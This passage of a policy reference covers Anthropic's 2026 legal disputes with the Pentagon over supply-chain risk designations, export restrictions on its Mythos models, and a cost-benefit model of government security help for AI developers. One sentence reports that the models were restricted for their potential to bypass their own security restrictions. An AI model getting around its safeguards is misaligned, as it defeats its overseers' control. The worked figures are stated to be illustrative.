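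On 8 April the Washington court refused to suspend the second designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with the Pentagon's supply of AI during a war. *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the Pentagon reaffirmed the designation on 3 June and that Anthropic challenged that decision too. The court combined the two challenges.

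Lin's final ruling on 27 August mostly favored Anthropic. She held that the government had punished the company for its speech, denied it a fair process and misused a law aimed at hostile saboteurs. Anthropic lost its claim that the president had violated the separation of powers. National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026) reports that Lin made her ban on the measures permanent and refused the government even a short delay.

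The appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation a month later. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the result depended heavily on the meaning of "manipulate". In the majority's view, a company manipulates its product if it trains it to refuse certain tasks, whatever the company's motive. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a "critical defense system" using Claude might "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

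This interpretation could affect any AI developer that sells to the US government, because they all train their models to refuse some requests. Judge Karen Henderson objected in her dissent that a contractor would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk a designation. A safety agreement might require developers to train their models to refuse certain requests, and a developer that complied could then be excluded from military work under the majority's interpretation.

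The two courts also disagreed about why the government acted. Lin relied on Michael's complaint about Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" and on the timing of the announcement, one day after Amodei's public refusal. The Washington majority found no causal link between Anthropic's advocacy and the government's action, noting that the Pentagon had tolerated such advocacy for years and acted only when Anthropic rejected a contract term.

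The timing fits both accounts. Hegseth made his threat two days before Amodei's public refusal, which suggests that the contract term mattered, but the press had already been covering the dispute for weeks. Michael's memo is stronger evidence for Lin's view, because he gave the publicity as a reason for raising the company's risk level. Developers have cause for concern whether the trigger was public criticism or a refusal to change a contract.

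On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) says such requests are unlikely to succeed, but that the dissent and the conflicting California ruling improve Anthropic's chances. The law firm also notes that the government only had to win one of the two cases.

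### The export restrictions of June 2026

In June, the Commerce Department imposed worldwide export restrictions on two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. This time the administration cited the models' potential to bypass their own security restrictions, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules*.

Anthropic disabled both models for all its customers, including Americans. According to Mint, it told investors that it did so to make sure it complied. An online service can't always tell where its users are or what nationality they hold. Nationality can matter under an export restriction even for users in the US, because US export rules generally treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national there as an export to that person's home country.

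Those rules could also have affected Anthropic's own staff. An Indian engineer in San Francisco, for example, might need a government licence to keep working on a controlled model's weights. The rules less clearly cover a foreign customer who only asks the model a question, because the customer never receives the technology behind it. Mint's summary of Anthropic's prospectus doesn't explain how the June order treated either group.

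The government lifted the restrictions a few weeks later, after agreeing on guardrails with Anthropic. FedScoop doesn't describe them. The two sides settled this dispute much faster than the one with the Pentagon, perhaps because Anthropic could strengthen its safeguards without giving up a principle. Amodei's talks with senior White House officials in April about working together on Mythos may also have helped, but no public evidence shows that they did.

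A developer couldn't have avoided this risk by staying away from the intelligence agencies, because the restrictions applied to the models themselves, and the government could impose similar ones on a company that had never sold it anything.

### NSA's use of the models

The NSA is part of the department that designated Anthropic a risk. Yet in April, while one of the two designations was still in force, news reports cited by Lin said the NSA and NASA had begun deploying Mythos. Lin thought this was hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. The Washington majority was less troubled because it considered the government's continued work with Anthropic limited. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer found that description hard to reconcile with the facts.

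Mythos is so good at finding software flaws that the NSA had an obvious reason to make an exception. A government may keep using a model it values this much even while it punishes the company that made it.

Parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 in June after the White House imposed limits (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*). The reason only some offices lost access may have been technical. Anthropic can turn off a model running on its own service, but it told the California court that it couldn't shut down one installed on Pentagon systems. An office with an installed copy could therefore have kept using it while an office using the online service was cut off.

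Anthropic's reported contract with the NSA includes a clause on Americans' data, although it is unclear whether the two sides have signed the contract. Surveillance of Americans was one of the two subjects on which Anthropic and the Pentagon couldn't agree. If the NSA has accepted a binding limit, another developer could ask for the same terms, but an unsigned draft would show only that the two sides had discussed a limit.

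### The losses Anthropic claimed

Anthropic told the California court that more than 100 business customers had contacted it about the measures, expressing "deep fear, confusion, and doubt". One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year replaced Claude with a competitor's model for work with the Food and Drug Administration. Others considered ending their use of Claude.

The larger figures were forecasts of what would happen if all the measures stood. Anthropic feared that it would lose 50% to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and other clients connected to the Pentagon, and estimated that the measures would reduce its total 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. Lin's order in March prevented the measures from taking full effect, so nobody could test these forecasts.

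By October Anthropic was claiming that the blacklisting had cost it billions of dollars in business, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. In the prospectus that Mint described that month, Anthropic said more cautiously that it "may experience material revenue losses or business disruptions" because of the February measures. It also warned that the government could again impose restrictions like those in June.

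These losses, if real, are hard to see in the accounts because Anthropic's revenue grew so fast in 2026. The Washington judges also doubted that the designation had badly damaged the company's reputation, noting that investors had reportedly valued it at more than $900 billion since then. But a company can grow fast and be highly valued while still losing customers and billions of dollars in sales.

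Anthropic earns very little from government agencies, so any loss would come mostly from private companies that also work for the government. The surviving designation affects what those companies use "as part of the performance of" a federal contract. It isn't clear whether that includes an accounting program that runs on Claude and only indirectly supports the work. National Law Review suggests some contractors may remove Anthropic's products entirely to avoid the question. A developer that sells nothing to the government could lose customers in the same way.

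### Whether closeness or refusal led to the sanctions

On one reading, Anthropic's close ties to the government made it a target. Anthropic says it was the first frontier developer to put models on the government's classified networks, and by 2026 the Pentagon relied on Claude enough that removing it would take months. That reliance gave the Pentagon a reason to threaten to compel the company to cooperate. It would have had less reason to care about the terms of use of a company whose models it had never used.

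Mortlock and colleagues advise companies to consider the risks to their business and reputation before negotiating with the administration, which is consistent with this reading. But they wrote within days of the announcement, and lawyers tend to advise caution.

The other reading is that the government punished Anthropic for refusing to drop its two restrictions. OpenAI, Google and xAI also had Pentagon contracts, and the government didn't designate any of them a supply-chain risk. OpenAI announced its agreement for classified work the same day Hegseth announced the measures against Anthropic. Anthropic had also worked with the Pentagon under its restrictions for about two years without being punished. Close ties alone therefore don't explain the measures.

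The evidence favours the second reading, but both can be partly true. Anthropic could refuse a new contract term only because it was already a supplier, and its refusal mattered more because the Pentagon depended on Claude. A better comparison would be a developer with no government contracts that refused a similar demand, but there is no such public case from 2026.

Security help creates a different kind of dependence. If a developer stops attending NSA briefings, the Pentagon does not lose a tool its forces use, so it has less reason to retaliate. The risk of retaliation would be greater if the developer had given NSA a special version of its model in return for the help, because the agency would lose that model if the partnership ended.

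The Pentagon's own investigators had approved Anthropic for a facility clearance while both restrictions were in place, but this didn't prevent the designation. A developer that lets a government agency vet its staff or test its network may become harder to steal from, but it can't count on the results to protect it in a political dispute.

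## How much the costs take off the value of the offer

A government that offers security help as a reason to join a safety agreement needs to know how much the help is worth after its costs. Nobody has published an estimate for any developer. The formula below is this reference's own. The examples use invented numbers to illustrate how the benefits and costs interact, so they are not evidence of how large either is.

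N = d × L × (1 − s) − (v + r + w + q × K)

- **N** is the net value of the help to the developer over a year.
- **d** is how much the help lowers the yearly chance that someone steals the model weights.
- **L** is what a theft would cost the developer itself.
- **s** is the share of that protection the developer could get without the agreement.
- **v** is the cost of letting an agency see into its models, networks and data.
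- **r** is what it can expect to lose because customers trust it less.
- **w** is what clearances and nationality rules cost it in staffing.
- **q** is the added chance that the government compels it to do something, and **K** is what that would cost.

A developer will join the agreement to get the help only if N is larger than the cost of joining, such as the sales it loses by delaying a release until testers finish.

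### A worked example

Suppose the help lowers the yearly chance of theft from 10% to 6%, so d is 0.04. A theft would cost the developer $20 billion, and it could get half of the protection elsewhere. Before any costs, the help is worth:

0.04 × $20 billion × (1 − 0.5) = $400 million a year

The help also adds one percentage point to the yearly chance of a government order that would cost the developer $10 billion, so q × K is $100 million. The first column of figures in the table adds the other costs, and the next two each change one assumption.

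| $ million a year | Base case | Customers react twice as badly | More protection available elsewhere (s = 0.65) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value before costs | 400 | 400 | 280 |
| Visibility (v) | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Loss of trust (r) | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| Staffing (w) | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Compulsion (q × K) | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| **Net value (N)** | **110** | **10** | **−10** |

In the base case, the costs take off almost three-quarters of the offer's value. The remaining $110 million wouldn't persuade the developer to join an agreement that cost it $150 million a year, though it might if the agreement had other benefits.

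N is sensitive to errors because it is a fairly small difference between two large numbers. Each percentage point of d is worth $100 million, and nobody has measured d. RAND's researchers estimated how likely various attacks on a developer were to succeed, not how far an NSA briefing or test would lower those odds. L is almost as uncertain. The $20 billion could be too low, since it is only about 2% of the $900 billion at which investors reportedly valued Anthropic, or too high, since stolen weights lose value quickly as better models appear.

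### What developers can get without the agreement

Frontier developers can buy or build a good deal of protection. Google and Microsoft have their own red teams, and Anthropic and OpenAI appear to occasionally hire outsiders to test their networks, according to Mitch and colleagues. AI companies also share information about threats and weaknesses through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The RAND team thinks such groups may help companies share things they would hesitate to tell the government.

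Private firms can counter some espionage themselves. Constantin mentions a bug in an OpenAI meeting room among recent cases, and a company doesn't need an intelligence agency to search its rooms for microphones. In December 2020 the security company FireEye exposed the SolarWinds hacking campaign, which had also reached several federal agencies. But sometimes the government detects an attack first, as in 2023, when the State Department noticed Chinese hackers in its email and alerted Microsoft, whose service they had broken into.

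Classified intelligence is much harder to replace. The Pentagon runs a voluntary programme that gives defence contractors threat information and free security services. *DC3 Seeks New Contractors for DCISE Voluntary Cyber Information-Sharing Program* (Host, 2026) quotes the programme's director, Terry Kalka, as saying that 95% of its threat data can't be found in commercial sources. Kalka was recruiting members at the time, and unique information isn't always useful. If he is roughly right, s is close to zero for this kind of information, while it may be well above a half for network tests.

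The government already gives away some of the help. NSA offers free cybersecurity services to any company with a Pentagon contract or access to the Pentagon's non-public information. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI would have qualified through their Pentagon contracts, although the later designation may complicate Anthropic's eligibility. These services count towards s because a developer can get them without signing a safety agreement.

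A government could make its help a stronger inducement by withdrawing it from developers that don't sign. That would lower s and raise N, but it would also make those developers easier to steal from.

### How many companies accept free government help

In several programmes, few of the companies that could get free government help have taken it, which suggests that the benefits don't clearly outweigh the drawbacks. This is only indirect evidence about frontier developers, because most of these companies are much smaller and fewer spies target them.

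CISA's Automated Indicator Sharing sends its members technical signs of attacks, such as hostile internet addresses, directly from computer to computer. It had 74 members outside the federal government in 2016, 252 in 2020 and 87 in 2024, according to the DHS Office of Inspector General's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025). The number of federal agencies in the scheme also fell by 65%, from 52 to 18. Federal agencies have no customers to lose and little reason to hide their weaknesses from CISA, so the fall is more likely to have happened because members didn't find the information worth the trouble than because companies distrusted the government.

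The inspectors also found that one company supplied 89% of the information in the scheme's public collection in 2024. They asked 135 members for their opinion of the service, and only ten replied, who called it useful. In the formula, this programme's problem looks more like a low d than high costs.

The Pentagon's programme for contractors has grown, but from a low base. About 1,000 of the 12,000 eligible companies belonged to it in early 2024, according to the Federal Register's *Department of Defense (DoD)’s Defense Industrial Base (DIB) Cybersecurity (CS) Activities* (2024). At that time members needed a facility clearance. Between 2016 and 2022, applications rose from 72 to about 146 among eligible companies and from 8 to about 120 among ineligible companies. Many companies without a clearance evidently wanted the help.

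The Pentagon dropped the programme's clearance requirement in April 2024, which made about 80,000 companies eligible. It expected a tenth of them to apply. Two years later the programme had 1,300 members, according to Host. A brief pause in admissions explains some of the shortfall, but the clearance rule can't have been the main reason most companies stayed out.

NSA's centre for working with industry had signed up more than 1,000 partners by May 2024. An NSA official told ClearanceJobs that its staff particularly enjoy helping small and medium-sized businesses that can't afford good security. Those businesses have few alternatives, while a frontier developer can pay for them. But a frontier developer also has far more to lose from a theft, so low uptake among small contractors doesn't prove that it would refuse.

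Frontier developers have been much more willing to accept model testing by CAISI, and five have signed agreements. CAISI is a civilian body and its tests don't require developers to open their corporate networks, so v and r are probably lower than they would be with NSA. But the developers may also have signed to earn goodwill in Washington, which has nothing to do with security.

### Which developers gain most

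The formula includes only the costs that the partnership adds. NSA's judgement of a developer's models is not one of them, because no developer can opt out of the agency's classified assessments (Breaking Defense, 2026). A developer can decline only the next step, giving the government access to an unreleased model, so only that access counts towards v.

A developer whose Pentagon work is already public has also lost some of the customers who object to such ties. If that halved the further loss from a security partnership, r would be $50 million and N would rise to $160 million.

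Developers that already have cleared staff also gain more, because they have already paid some of the staffing cost. If w fell from $60 million to $20 million, N would rise to $150 million. But such a developer may already receive some classified warnings, and if that raised s by just five percentage points, the $40 million gain would disappear. Clearances alone also don't bring companies in. Before 2024, every company eligible for the Pentagon's programme had a clearance, and more than nine in ten hadn't joined.

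Security help is least attractive to the developers that are most wary of the government. Suppose joining the agreement costs $50 million a year. A developer in the base case would still gain $60 million, so it joins. A developer that expects twice the loss of trust values the help at only $10 million, so the government would have to offer it at least $40 million more in some other form. The help could therefore mostly benefit developers that were already willing to work with the government. Mitch and colleagues similarly rate voluntary collaboration as the weakest of their four approaches to securing AI, partly because it improves security only at the firms that take part.

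A developer may also turn down worthwhile help because it has to estimate d and s without knowing about the many state attacks that stay secret. A classified briefing could show the developer that it is in more danger than it thinks, but it would get the briefing only after joining. The government could solve this by giving one briefing before asking the developer to sign.

### The public's share of the loss

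L covers only the developer's own loss. A stolen model could also help a foreign military or criminals, and the developer wouldn't pay for most of that harm. Suppose a theft would cost everyone else $40 billion. In the base case the help lowers the chance of theft by two percentage points more than the developer could manage without it, so the public gains:

0.02 × $40 billion = $800 million a year

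That is more than seven times the developer's net gain. When s is 0.65, the public would still gain $560 million, but the developer would lose $10 million, so it refuses. The government would then do well to pay the developer to accept.

Making the help free isn't enough, because fees aren't what deters developers. A defence contractor can join the Pentagon's programme for only the few hundred dollars that a digital certificate costs, yet most have stayed out. A government would do better to cover the costs in the formula. It could pay for clearances, or promise compensation if data leak from the agency. Such payments would be hard to set, since developers would have an incentive to exaggerate their losses.

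### When a developer should wait

Some forms of help are hard to undo. A developer can revoke a red team's access, but the agency will still know how the network is laid out. A developer that expects to learn more about the costs soon may therefore do better to wait, even if joining would be worthwhile on average.

Suppose the developer in the base case doesn't know how customers and the government will behave. There is an even chance that r and q × K will both be zero, which would make N $310 million, or that both will be twice as high, which would make it −$90 million. The average is still $110 million. By watching a rival's partnership for a year, the developer can find out which is true. Over five years, ignoring interest, its choices are:

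| Choice | Expected total, $ million |
|---|---|
| Join now, with no way to leave | 5 × 110 = 550 |
| Wait a year, then join if the costs are low | ½ × 4 × 310 = 620 |
| Join now, and leave after a year if the costs are high | 110 + (½ × 4 × 310) = 730 |

The right to leave makes joining at once the best choice instead of the worst. But the last figure assumes that all the costs stop when the developer leaves. If the developer kept losing more than $55 million a year because of what the agency had learned, waiting would again be better.

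A theft can't be undone, so a developer that has reason to expect an attack this year shouldn't wait for a rival to join a partnership first. If every developer waits, none of them will learn how such a partnership goes. The government could offer better terms to the first developer to join, and publish how the partnership went.

The history of CAISI's agreements loosely fits this pattern. Google, Microsoft and xAI signed 21 months after OpenAI and Anthropic, and by then they could see how the first two had fared. But Anthropic's Mythos model had also alarmed Washington about AI and hacking, which may have mattered more in their decision to sign.

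### Which forms of help are the best value

The next table divides the base case's $400 million of value and $290 million of costs among four forms of help. It also includes a purple-team test, which a developer could accept in place of a red-team test. The last column gives the protection's value per dollar of cost.

| $ million a year | Value before costs | v | r | w | q × K | Total cost | Value per $1 of cost |
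|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tearlines | 60 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | $12.00 |
| Briefings for cleared staff | 80 | 2 | 10 | 5 | 3 | 20 | $4.00 |
| Purple-team test | 140 | 18 | 35 | 5 | 47 | 105 | $1.33 |
| Red-team test | 200 | 23 | 65 | 5 | 85 | 178 | $1.12 |
| Staff vetting | 60 | 5 | 20 | 50 | 12 | 87 | $0.69 |

The top of the ranking is more certain than the bottom. Tearlines have almost no drawbacks for a developer, so they would be worthwhile even if they gave much less protection than the table assumes. The order of the two tests depends on how much customers and regulators care about the difference between them, which nobody knows.

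Vetting comes last mainly because the table is based on full clearances with a citizenship rule. If a simple name check caught as many spies and cut the staffing cost from $50 million to $20 million, vetting would only just pay for itself. Vetting could also be worth more to a developer whose main fear is an employee with a false identity.

Tearlines have a high return per dollar, but they provide less than a sixth of the package's protection, and a red-team test still adds $22 million to N. The developer does best with tearlines, briefings and a purple-team test, which together leave it $150 million, compared with $110 million for the full package.

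That choice would be worse for the public, because the smaller package lowers the chance of theft by 1.4 percentage points instead of two. If a theft would do the public $40 billion of harm, the public would lose $240 million a year of protection while the developer gained $40 million. The government could afford to pay the developer that $40 million if it wanted the developer to accept the full package.

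### How the government could change the offer

A government can reduce several of the costs by changing the terms of the help, but most of the changes also reduce the protection.

| Change | What it lowers | Protection it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Tearlines in place of secret briefings | w, and some of v and r | Details that could reveal the agency's sources |
| Purple-team tests in place of red-team tests | r, q and a little of v | A test of whether defenders notice an intruder |
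| Narrow scope and a time limit | v, r and q | Weaknesses outside the limits |
| A civilian intermediary | r and some of v | Speed and some classified knowledge |
| A right to leave | q, and the reason to wait | Nothing until the developer leaves |

Tearlines may leave out more detail than they have to. Federal inspectors found that some agencies prefer to share threat information only within the government, or withhold it to protect their operations, according to Mondaq's *IG Report Finds Cyber Info Sharing Works But Barriers Remain*. Many agencies also can't move information from classified systems to unclassified ones. A developer could get some of the missing detail by having a few employees cleared. The government already does this on a modest scale. In 2024, CISA maintained 1,991 security clearances for people in the private sector, 396 of them new.

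**Narrow scope** has worked in at least one case. In December 2026 NSA said that leading AI companies had told it about discoveries affecting the security of some encryption systems now in use. Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and several other technology companies then publicly backed the government's advice to upgrade. This is only indirect evidence about security help from NSA, because here the companies were helping the agency. But the subject was specific, and the companies could discuss it without showing the agency their own networks or customers' data. Their public support also suggests that they expected little harm to their reputations.

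A time limit can also narrow the offer, as in the June executive order's 30 days of early access. It would weaken a network test more than a model test, because some intrusions take months. Limits on scope can also weaken a test. One confined to a single agency's network would have missed CISA's route into a partner organisation.

CAISI could act as **a civilian intermediary**, passing on warnings from NSA and keeping developers' names from the agency. It is already the government's main contact for AI companies (PYMNTS, *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests*). But developers can't control how independent CAISI remains. In May 2026 spy agencies and the Commerce Department were reportedly at odds over who should test models, and the White House seemed to favour the spy agencies, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role*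 (2026). The executive order then gave NSA's director the final say on which models it covers.

Soon afterwards, reports emerged that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its test results, which prompted the Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026). If customers can't see what the intermediary does, it will reassure them less, and r will fall less than the developer hoped. CISA, another civilian agency, may be a better choice for network tests, although it may know less than NSA about foreign spies' latest methods.

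The agency can also work with the developer through an ordinary company. According to NSA's *DIB Cybersecurity Services*, NSA provides some services through commercial firms, including one that blocks connections to known hostile internet addresses. The agency doesn't have to enter the network to provide it. This filter stops only threats that someone has already identified, so it can't replace a test.

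**A right to leave** exists on paper in several programmes. Companies that work with the NSA's centre don't have to report incidents to it, and both sides sign a non-disclosure agreement. The June order's framework is also voluntary, and NPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) says any regulation would have to come from Congress. These terms lower q, but a later president can replace an executive order. Agreements can also change after a developer has joined, as when OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated theirs to match CAISI's new instructions.

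A developer may also find it hard to refuse a request that isn't an order. The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give their newest models to Britain's AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. Anthropic appears to have complied, and didn't give the institute Mythos 5.1. No public evidence links the request to security help, but a developer that relied on the NSA's warnings might find such requests harder to refuse. An informal request would probably harm the developer less than a legal order but is much more likely, so a careful estimate of q × K would include both.

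The right to leave also creates a problem for the government, which wants developers to stay in the agreement for fear of losing its help. But the more a developer expects to depend on that help, the more it will worry about joining. One solution is to let developers drop any form of help without leaving the agreement. A developer could then try one red-team test, decline a second and still receive briefings.
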